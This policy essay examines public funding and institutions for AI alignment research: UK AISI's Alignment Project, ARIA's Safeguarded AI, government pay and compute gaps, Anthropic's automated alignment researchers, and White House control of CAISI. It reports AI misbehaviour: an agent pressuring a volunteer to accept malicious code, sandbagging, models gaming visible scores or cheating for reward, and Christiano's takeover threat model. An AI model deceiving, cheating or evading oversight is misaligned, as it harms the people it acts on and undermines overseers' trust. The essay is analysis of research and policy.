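Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If this still holds for large models, a developer could estimate the odds of different outcomes in advance. The researchers also hope to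 steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones.

They will also test whether a change to attention blocks, a central component of current language models, makes training faster and improves performance. This part is capabilities research. It may be necessary, because no developer will adopt an optimiser that trains worse models. But it would also help a company with no interest in alignment, so the project should get credit as alignment research only if the steering works.

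Many of the winners are established academics from other fields, whom the institute set out to attract. Ben Van Roy, of Stanford's department of management science and engineering, won an award for a mathematical project (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Four Canadian researchers also won awards, two of them at the research institute Amii. The Canadian AI Safety Institute funded these four awards through its own research programme (Amii, 2026). The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared selection process for several funders, and not all of the money is British public money.

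### Too early for results

It is too early to say whether the projects were worth paying for. UK AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months and that others last six to 24 months. If work began in March 2026, the shortest projects would have ended that July and the longest would run until March 2028, with papers following later. So far, the institute's project descriptions cover only what the researchers intend to do.

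The number of applications is weak evidence of success. It suggests that many more people would work on alignment if they had the money, but academics are used to describing their existing work in the language of whatever grant is available. Irving's estimate of about 100 very promising applications is more informative, although he made it while asking donors for money.

It is harder to tell whether the same research would have happened without the grants. Another UK AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's five criteria don't explicitly require this, though applicants had to explain in their budgets why they needed the money. The grants probably mattered more to some projects than to others. An economist who had never worked on AI may have changed subject because of the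 grant, but LawZero exists to build systems like Scientist AI and would presumably have looked for the money elsewhere.

LawZero's award also raises a question of fairness, because Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI's rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advising the project is not the same as selecting its grants. LawZero may well have won on merit, but a public funder should explain how it handled such a connection. The institute did not do so in its announcement, which presents LawZero's project as the first example.

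How open the results are will depend on who funded the project. The institute says funders will decide any limits on publication case by case, generally under standard grant rules, with further considerations for projects backed by venture capital. It accepts code, experiments and prototypes as well as papers. A company could therefore complete its project successfully and give the public much less to check than a university would.

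### Grants with narrower aims

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 a project for work on problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Most of this work is security research rather than alignment research. The Systemic Safety Grants, the first scheme the institute delivered, went to 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. These projects may be valuable, but they should not count towards a total for alignment.

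American agencies have also paid for related work. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly with philanthropic money, to study the safety of systems that learn from data. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called GARD on defending models against people who tamper with their inputs. Researchers in GARD released open-source software that others can use to test such defences, but it does little to address models that misbehave when nobody is attacking them.

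### The second round

In February 2026, the British government announced the awards and promised a second round that summer, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, the fund's website still said that applications were expected to reopen in summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, but said that the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

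At least three things may have got in the way. Members of the team that ran the fund were leaving for Resolution, whose launch Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that June. The money may also have run out, since the institute says the first round awarded more than £27 million, the whole sum it had announced. In July the Prime Minister broke up the department whose application portal and staff had handled the grants.

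The departures seem the most likely explanation. The scheme needed experts to read hundreds of expressions of interest, help 101 applicants rewrite their proposals and keep in touch with 60 projects, typically through monthly calls. Few people can do that for theoretical alignment research, and several of them had just left. But this explanation is based only on timing. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving does not connect his departure with the fund, and he says he will keep advising the institute.

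The creation of Resolution also suggests that some of the people who ran the grants now see more promise in spending money another way. Resolution wants to put specialists in different areas of theory into one organisation, because progress in one area often depends on another. For example, researchers working on debate need learning theory to work out whether ordinary training would ever find the honest strategy. Resolution argues that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get very few chances to help each other.

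Companies may also refuse to share their most capable models with outsiders who have weak security, and one large organisation can afford better security than dozens of small teams. Resolution wants to raise an initial $100–150 million, roughly three to four times the total for the Alignment Project. Its founders do not criticise the fund, and say that academics and smaller organisations are still best placed to work on some problems. But if they are right about how alignment research makes progress, 60 separate grants are a slow way to achieve it, and a government would do better to fund fewer, larger groups.

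Grants do have an advantage for early-career researchers. An Alignment Project grant can pay for doctoral students and postdocs, while Resolution does not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that its recruitment could reduce their opportunities. But UK AISI did not intend the grant to cover a full four-year doctorate, so a student who moves into alignment for 18 months will need other funding afterwards. A programme meant to build a field loses much of its value if it runs only once, because the newcomers it attracted may go back to their old subjects.

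### The companies' share

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, which pays for roughly 12 projects at the average grant size. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contribute computing power. This arrangement is attractive to a government because the companies creating the problem pay for some of the work on it, and taxpayers get more research for the same money.

Tom Quinn points out in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* that £27 million is negligible compared with what the industry spends on developing AI. He also notes that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion when it made its pledge. The pledge was less than a thousandth of one per cent of that valuation. OpenAI could therefore stop paying with no noticeable effect on its finances, while the fund would lose a fifth of its money. This gives the company some potential influence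 over the fund, even if it never seeks it.

OpenAI denies having influence over the awards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its funding "does not create a new program or selection process" and would not affect the existing one. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. The company also said, sensibly, that it is worth paying outsiders because they can try ideas that don't fit any one developer's plans and that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

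The rules support this only in part. An assessment panel and a selection board choose the projects, and OpenAI contributed after UK AISI had reviewed the applications. But UK AISI told applicants that certain funders, which it did not name, might apply their own scoring. A funder that scores proposals can steer its money towards the ones it likes, whatever the main panel thinks. A list showing which funder paid for each project, and whether that funder had scored it, would best settle the matter.

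Companies could also influence which questions get funded. AISI says its expert advisers will guide the fund's direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Both have relevant research expertise, and it would be hard to assemble a good advisory board in this field without anyone connected to a developer. The other advisers include Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research.

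Officials at the institute who hope for more money from a company might also reject a proposal they know it would dislike, even if nobody asks them to. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. UK AISI's report on the July incident is mildly reassuring, because it named models from Anthropic and OpenAI while both companies were backing the fund. But the report came from the institute's own staff, so it doesn't show how a selection board would treat a proposal that a funder disliked.

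Company funding does less harm here because the Alignment Project mainly pays for remedies for misaligned behaviour, which developers have good reason to want. Companies would have a much stronger motive to interfere if they were paying for tests of their own products. Researchers own what they produce, but they give the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, which makes it easier for developers to use the results. This is probably good in the case of remedies, because they protect people only if developers apply them.

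### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is more than twice as large as the Alignment Project. Transformer reports that it was announced in 2024 and has £59 million in funding. ARIA's original plan relied on a mathematical proof that a computer can check, whereas debate relies on a person to judge the last small claim in an argument.

The plan needs three things, which an electricity grid can illustrate. The first is a model of the world, here a mathematical description of how power stations, cables and demand behave, including how uncertain each of them is. Engineers then write a specification of what must not happen. They might require that the chance of a major blackout in any year stays below one in 1,000. Finally, an AI system proposes a way of running the grid, with a proof that the proposal meets the specification if the model is right. A simple program checks the proof, and the operators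 reject any proposal that fails.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it works. Even a very clever system trying to cause a blackout could not get a harmful plan past a sound checker unless it found a gap in the model or the specification. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it is extremely difficult. Mechanical checking avoids the systematic mistakes that human judges may make, which Buhl and colleagues worried a debater would learn to exploit.

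The guarantee then depends on whether the model and the specification are right. Suppose the proof limits the chance of a blackout to 0.1% if the model is right, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Together, these guarantee only that the chance of a blackout is at most 5.1%. A proof 100 times stronger would lower this limit to 5.001%, while halving the chance of an error in the model would lower it to 2.6%. Better proofs therefore add almost nothing once the model is the weakest part.

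Resolution notes that frontier AI models have recently made progress in mathematical research, including answering a long-standing conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. If this progress continues, proofs should become much easier to produce. The same systems could help write a model of a grid, but somebody would still have to check whether the real grid behaves that way. Specifications are similarly hard to get right. A rule against blackouts, for example, would allow a plan that keeps the lights on by making electricity unaffordable. Resolution's founders suspect that even in mathematics, choosing good definitions may be the hardest part.

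A grid is also an easier case, because engineers already have good models of it. It's much less clear what a model of the world would contain for an agent like the one in the July incident. The specification would have to define deception, and the model would have to predict how strangers respond to messages. Safeguarded AI could succeed in power stations and factories and still leave the problem of how general-purpose agents behave largely unsolved.

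ARIA has continued to fund the programme, and a call for further funding remains open. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes teams working on formal verification (proving that a design meets its specification) and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics that can help join models of different systems). Other teams study how people and institutions would use such guarantees. As with the Alignment Project, a list of teams doesn't show what the research has achieved. The most persuasive result would be a guarantee that engineers were willing to rely on for a working piece of infrastructure in their charge.

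## Does government work lag behind the companies?

The longest Alignment Project grants could run until 2028, and companies will probably have replaced today's models several times by then. Delays like this are one reason critics expect public research to trail the companies'. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Alignment research needs the newest models, a lot of computing power and people with scarce skills.
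2. Companies have more of all three than governments do.
3. Researchers with less of them finish later, or make do with older and weaker systems.

If government work lags behind the companies, its alignment research comes late or studies the wrong systems. CEI predicts that a state-built AI model "would be obsolete before it was finished". An obsolete product is nearly worthless, but a research finding can stay true after the model it came from has gone, so the argument needs more support when applied to alignment research. Companies plainly have more money, chips and staff. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and how much of the research requires closing it.

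### People and pay

London offers the clearest pay comparison because UK AISI and Anthropic both recruit alignment researchers there. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, was for a team that studies whether people can still understand and monitor AI models. Most of the institute's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and it expected to fill this job at between £85,000 and £95,000. Anthropic has advertised alignment research in London at nearly three times the pay expected for this job.

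The American gap is similar. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) was a job testing advanced models at CAISI. The table compares it with two San Francisco jobs, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*.

| Employer | Place | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | London | £85,000–£95,000 (up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates) |
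| Anthropic | London | £250,000–£270,000 plus equity |
| NIST (for CAISI) | United States | $121,785–$197,200 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | $250,000–$445,000 plus equity |

The top of CAISI's pay range is well below the bottom of either company's. Another listing for Anthropic's London job gives a range of 260,000 to 370,000, presumably in pounds, so the British gap may be wider than the table shows. UK AISI's pension narrows the gap slightly. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, but about half of a researcher's pay is a technical allowance that isn't pensionable, so the contribution on a £90,000 package is about £12,800.

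UK AISI could not easily match Anthropic's salaries. Raising the pay of 100 researchers from £90,000 to £250,000 would cost £16 million a year, more than a quarter of the institute's budget. A government can't avoid the problem by paying universities to do the work, because they also pay much less than companies. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the average pay of an American computer science professor at $113,000 and that of a research scientist at companies such as Meta at $335,000, again about three times as much.

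Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wants the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Such temporary posts probably suit testing better than theory, because a newcomer can be useful in testing within months, while a theoretical problem may take years.

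Low pay has not stopped UK AISI from hiring, however. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff, and UK AISI says they include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute offers things a company may not, such as freedom from pressure to ship a product and early access to several developers' models. People who already worry about AI may accept a third of a company salary in return.

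The headcount is a weak guide to how much alignment research the institute can do. It comes from the institute and the department that ran it, and it includes people who test for hacking or biological risks as well as alignment researchers. It also counts all technical staff equally, so Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team could leave for Resolution without changing "over 100", even though few people could replace them.

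CAISI's hiring problems go beyond pay. It requires US citizenship, while AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas. For a technical post on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI used a fast-track hiring power that NIST reserves for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". New recruits may have to complete a one-year trial period, and they lose the job at the end of it unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. Some may also have noticed that the centre's director lost his post within days in April 2026.

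By the end of September, though, none of the six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page was hiring, so a shortage of candidates was no longer keeping the centre small.

### Budgets

FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. At Anthropic's San Francisco salaries, that would pay 20 to 28 alignment researchers and leave nothing for computers or an office.

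Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. Both can be right, because they seem to use different figures for each country.

Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, which includes the regular $10 million and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that the centre receives over two years. The Associated Press counts only the regular money. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Neither outlet shows its working, so this is an inference,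 but it fits both ratios. Eight is the better guide to future funding because the loan is temporary.

The American figure may rise. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Kratsios agreed that it could use more, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum. But Transformer reports that a procedural rule caps the bill at $20 million.

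Britain plans to keep the institute's budget flat at £60 million a year, which DSIT describes as enough "to maintain current operations". A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, and salaries for this kind of work seem likely to rise faster than most prices. The department drew up the plan before the July incident and before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, so ministers may still change it. If they don't, the institute will have to study much more capable models in 2030 with less money, after inflation, than it has now.

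### Computing power

The gap in chips is far larger than the gap in pay. Klyman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. Elon Musk's company xAI was using 100,000 H100s, then Nvidia's best AI chip, to train a single model, while Princeton had announced that it would buy 300. Academics who had any access to chips typically had one to eight.

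Switzerland's national supercomputing centre did better, with more than 10,000 H100s available to academics. That was a tenth of the xAI cluster rather than a three-hundredth, though many research groups had to share them. These figures are out of date, as governments and companies have both built more since. Britain launched its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025, and UK AISI's priority access to national machines puts it well ahead of an ordinary university department, but still far behind a company that trains frontier models.

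How much the gap in computing power matters depends on the experiment. Prompting a finished model takes a researcher hardly any chips, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning an open model, as the red team did for the sandbagging study, takes more, but a public institute can afford it. The gap mainly limits research on full-scale training.

OpenAI's job advert describes one such project. Monitors check models' reasoning for misbehaviour during the company's largest training runs, and staff then correct the rewards that encouraged it. A public researcher could build a small copy of this system, but nobody could be confident that a small training run goes wrong in the same ways as a large one, and only the company can check. The Stanford project on optimisers will have the same problem. If its method works on small models, a developer will have to decide whether to risk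 it on an expensive one.

### What companies let testers see

Outside researchers can have several kinds of access to a model, and each supports different work.

- With an interface, they can send the model requests and read its answers. This is enough to discover many kinds of bad behaviour.
- Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. They help a researcher judge whether a model made a mistake or knew what it was doing.
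- A version without safeguards has its filters switched off, so a tester can tell whether a model is unable to do something or is only being blocked.
- With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internal activity and retrain it.

UK AISI gets much of this. Its advert mentions pre-release access to several frontier models and "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs". In the July incident, it was running models with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. For experiments that involve retraining, the advert refers to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

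In the sandbagging study, the only method that worked every time was training the model on a correct example. An institute that lacks the weights of a company's model cannot use its own best technique on it, unless the company offers a fine-tuning service or does the training itself. If the company does the training, the institute would be relying on the company it is examining.

But government researchers have better access than any single company for comparing rival companies' models. One of the team's projects uses traces from several developers to benchmark how well people can monitor different models' reasoning. Anthropic knows much more about Claude than UK AISI does, but it has no obvious way to get OpenAI's raw traces, and OpenAI has no reason to share them.

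This access depends on the companies' consent. DSIT's annual report records access agreements with the major developers, but a company can still offer less access or offer it later. Governments can also interfere, as a US request to withhold models from UK AISI shows. Outsiders also know little about the terms. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and according to Transformer it gave no explanation.

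### What can change in seven months

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project at the end of July 2025 and announced the first grants in February 2026, about seven months later. Suppose the length of task the best models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. It would then grow about 3.4-fold in seven months. If models could complete two-hour tasks when the project launched, they could complete tasks of nearly seven hours when AISI announced the grants.

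A project that then took a year would finish after three more doublings, when the tasks would be about 27 times as long as at the launch. The result depends on the assumed pace. If the length doubled every seven months instead, it would have doubled only once before the grants arrived.

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that if AI improves at an increasing rate, an American agency that stays a fixed number of months behind in using it will fall further behind in capability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a company whose models handle eight-hour tasks is 5.6 hours ahead of an agency using models from seven months earlier. A year later, the company's models handle 64-hour tasks and the agency's handle 19-hour tasks, a gap of 45 hours. The ratio between them hasn't changed, however, so whether the agency is worse off depends on what it is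 trying to do.

For alignment, a delay matters most if a new kind of failure appears during it. An agent that loses track of its work after ten minutes cannot spend 34 hours pressing a volunteer to accept malicious code. A researcher who studied only such agents could work carefully and still miss the behaviour that UK AISI found in Mythos 5.

Measurements of a particular model go out of date fastest. A developer can learn little about a model's successor from how often the model deceives people, and a detector tuned to one model's behaviour may fail on the next. UK AISI's October investigation is already dated in this way, because newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Its more general finding, that a model's stated reasons may be rationalisations, has held up better.

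Theory hardly goes out of date in this sense. The theorem about prover-estimator debate applies to debaters of any ability, as long as its assumptions hold, and an economist's result about how to reward honesty still holds when a company releases a new model. But developers might change their training methods so much that nobody has a use for a theorist's result, or someone else might prove it first. The risk of someone else proving it first is growing as AI systems get better at mathematics.

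The seven-month delay is for one grant programme, and a government's own staff can move faster. UK AISI noticed the July incident within three days of its start and published a detailed explanation about three months later. At the assumed pace, tasks would have become about 1.7 times as long in those three months, which is much less growth than in seven.

### When companies automate the research

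A newer worry is that companies will use their own models to do alignment research. If AI agents can do in days what takes people months, and companies have the best agents first, public researchers could fall behind much faster than differences in salary would suggest.

Anthropic has published two experiments of this kind. One, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), is about how a weaker model can train a stronger one without holding it back. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. The Decoder reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with a shared forum and only vague starting instructions, then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

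However, the experiments used small open models from the Qwen family, and the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on its own Claude Sonnet 4. This supports the critics' point about studying the wrong systems. It also shows that companies themselves use small open models for alignment research, even when they have much better models of their own.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports the second, broader experiment, which they ran in August on Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled ten known problems one at a time, including deception, flattering the user and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. They proposed training methods and data, tested the retrained model on public benchmarks, and kept refining whatever raised its safety scores. They also had to preserve most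 of the model's general ability, because a model that refuses every request would score well on some safety tests but be useless.

An agent that can see its score may learn to raise it without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods in three ways the agents had not been optimising for: on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. The improvements held up in all three tests.

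According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. On average across the problems, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. The comparison is uneven, because the agents spent hours trying things and revising them, while the human benchmark was a set of ideas. Experienced researchers would presumably also do better if they could test and revise their ideas in the same way.

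The fuller paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result closest to real practice. Claude Sonnet 5 did the alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, that early version came close to the alignment scores of the version Anthropic released. Published training methods for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data in their alignment stages. According to the paper, these scores cover only the ten problems in the study, so they don't show that the early version was as well aligned overall as the released one.

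No government could have done that last experiment without Anthropic's help, because it needed an unreleased version of a frontier model. Governments could do the rest more easily, since customers can rent released versions of Claude and $18,000 is less than 0.2% of CAISI's annual budget. Automation might even ease public institutes' worst shortage, that of researchers, because an institute that cannot afford ten more may be able to afford many agents. UK AISI now requires applicants to be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

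Relying on this has two problems. Companies can use their newest models for months before anyone else can rent them, so they would keep a lead. An institute that used Claude to investigate Claude would also need some assurance that the agents were reporting honestly. The safety case for debate was meant to address that problem but could not yet solve it.

The agents also had an advantage that alignment researchers often lack, because somebody had already identified each problem and built a way to measure it, which made the tasks unusually "crisp". Before July 2026, an automated researcher could hardly have optimised against an agent's habit of deciding, for bad reasons, that a real person was part of a simulation, because UK AISI had to find the behaviour first. If companies become very good at fixing failures they can measure, finding unmeasured ones becomes more valuable. A public institute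 with access to several companies' models is reasonably well placed to do that.

### Coming second

Some government research is useful even when it comes after the companies' own work. Part of the job UK AISI advertised is reviewing companies' risk assessments and safety cases before they decide on a release. The developer always does its own analysis first in such cases, and the institute adds a second opinion from people who don't profit from the release.

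A check like this has to be finished before the decision it is meant to inform. The reviewers also have to know enough to recognise a weak argument, so the problem of pay applies here too. An institute a few months behind can probably still ask good questions about a new model, but one several years behind would not know what to look for, and a company could easily satisfy it.

Lag therefore does the most harm to remedies that must be applied during a frontier model's training, because a government can suggest a method but must wait for a company to try it. It does little harm to theory or to research on open models, provided that someone later checks whether the results hold for larger models. Outside testing falls in between, and the harm depends heavily on when companies grant access.

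Testing the right model early is not enough to influence a decision either. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable, and that the centre's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over among themselves.

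## Can a government institute stay independent of politics?

Presidential advisers could ignore CAISI's tests because, as Transformer points out, no law requires anyone in the federal government or at the AI companies to listen to the centre. White House officials could also decide who ran it and what it published, and in 2026 they reportedly did both.

No publicly funded institute is completely independent, and voters might not want one to be. The independence that matters for research is that staff can publish conclusions the government dislikes without losing their jobs. CAISI is a good test case, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

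### CAISI since 2025

The first renaming, in June 2025, removed the word "safety" from the centre's title but changed little about its work. More serious interference began in April 2026, when the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. The motive is less certain. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says officials acted once they realised that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says only that some officials felt the dispute was behind his removal.

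If those officials are right, the episode is particularly bad for alignment research. Few people have experience training frontier models, and nearly all of them got it at a handful of companies. A government that rejects people because of a dispute with their former employer has even fewer candidates to choose from.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an unnamed department official who said the appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

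The Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within six days of publishing it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on AI.

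Trump signed that order in June. About a week later, according to the same article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. This account also relies on unnamed people, but the halt itself seems well established, because the Associated Press and Transformer report it too and members of Congress began asking about it in August. The reason for the halt is less certain. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

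Other decisions fit the officials' suspicion. A national security memo published the same week as the order named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of security vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The initiative included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

The second renaming followed Trump's order on vocabulary. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, had its new title by 30 September 2026. According to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order covers reports and policy documents as well as websites. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so a CAISI scientist writing about an ordinary chatbot now has to find another way to make that distinction.

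In October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials out of the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. An unnamed Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns was removed.

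The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November appears to describe a looser version of this plan. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They requested anonymity to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. There is little reason to doubt that some such arrangement exists, since an unnamed White House official had already defended the October plan to The Information, but its terms remain unclear.

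Later in November the administration replaced Cairncross. A person familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal that Trump thought he lacked the credentials for the job (the article appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is doing the job until the Senate confirms Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on AI. If the October plan still stands, CAISI's senior scientists now answer partly to the head of America's intelligence agencies.

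### What happened to the research

CAISI's published assessments include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two open-weight models from Chinese companies. NDTV reports that CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates language models. CAISI had also published little alignment research, so the halt affected comparisons of finished models more than alignment research. The larger loss may be the work on methods that it could have published next.

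Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. If somebody asks an agent to book a flight, older tests check whether it booked the right one. The agent might pass after buying three wrong tickets first, and only a tester who examined every step would notice. NIST's normal job is to develop measurements that everybody can use, and companies and universities can't use a method that its staff can't publish.

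The Associated Press compares CAISI with the agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its results and sets national standards. If that agency kept its results secret, officials could still ban a dangerous car, but buyers would not know to avoid it and rival manufacturers could not learn from it. CAISI's internal assessments may likewise inform officials without helping anyone else.

The centre has also lost people. The most important for alignment is Christiano, who became its head of safety in 2024. Transformer reported that he still held the job in July 2026, but he has since left it and remains an adviser. The timing alone doesn't show that politics drove him out. He now mainly leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail completely. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

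Since leaving the post, he has publicly said what governments should do. In the Hinton Lectures in late 2026, he argued that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. He thinks current training produces models that seek high scores even by cheating, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Because the known remedies are only partial, he says development should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the security and risk management to stop it when stopping matters most.

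Christiano would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stresses that no quantitative model supports any particular number. The host, Rob Wiblin, says Christiano also called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Christiano was speaking for himself, and now that he has a role at the OpenAI Foundation, he has another institution to consider when he speaks.

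Wiblin complains that Christiano had published little in recent years, most of which he spent in government. Most countries expect civil servants to be discreet, so this isn't peculiar to the Trump administration. But one of the field's best-known experts gave his fullest public warning only after stepping down, which is a real drawback of government research.

### The British comparison

UK AISI's formal protections are not much stronger than CAISI's. It has no regulatory powers, and its move to the Cabinet Office was the prime minister's decision. When the government took "safety" out of the institute's name in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

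Alignment research did well after this change. The institute's research agenda, the Alignment Project and the institute's main results on debate and sandbagging all came later. Researchers who study whether algorithms treat some groups unfairly had more reason to object. A change of remit can therefore leave alignment research intact and still narrow what a public institute is willing to study.

UK AISI is also close to the people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Critics of the American reorganisation fear connections like these, but UK AISI has kept publishing. It released its reports on the July incident and on Mythos 5's behaviour while CAISI said nothing publicly about the same companies' models.

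This is good evidence that closeness doesn't have to silence researchers, but weaker evidence that UK AISI is independent, because nobody has seen what would happen if its findings seriously embarrassed ministers. The July report embarrassed the institute and two American companies. The institute's letter to Burnham suited him because he was calling for global action. A prime minister who wanted to reassure voters or investors might have preferred to keep it private. Some of the institute's work is also secret.

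### Influence at a price

There is a reasonable case for moving CAISI's leaders to the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that they needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press expect the move to make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. CAISI's distance from the president certainly did not help it in the dispute over Mythos. In Britain, by contrast, the institute wrote to the prime minister and he set up a Cabinet committee.

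However, CAISI may already have tried some of this closeness without much benefit. If Kratsios and Cairncross took up Lutnick's invitation in April, the halt to publication and the exclusion from Gold Eagle both happened during their six months as co-managers, and the centre's regular budget stayed the same. Perhaps an informal arrangement gave them too little reason to fight for the centre, and a formal one would work better.

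The two countries also seem to connect their institutes to political leaders differently. Leung works at the institute and brings its expertise to the prime minister, while under the American plan White House officials supervise CAISI's staff. The administration could have had the coordination it wanted without controlling what CAISI publishes, because scientists can advise a president without giving his aides that control.

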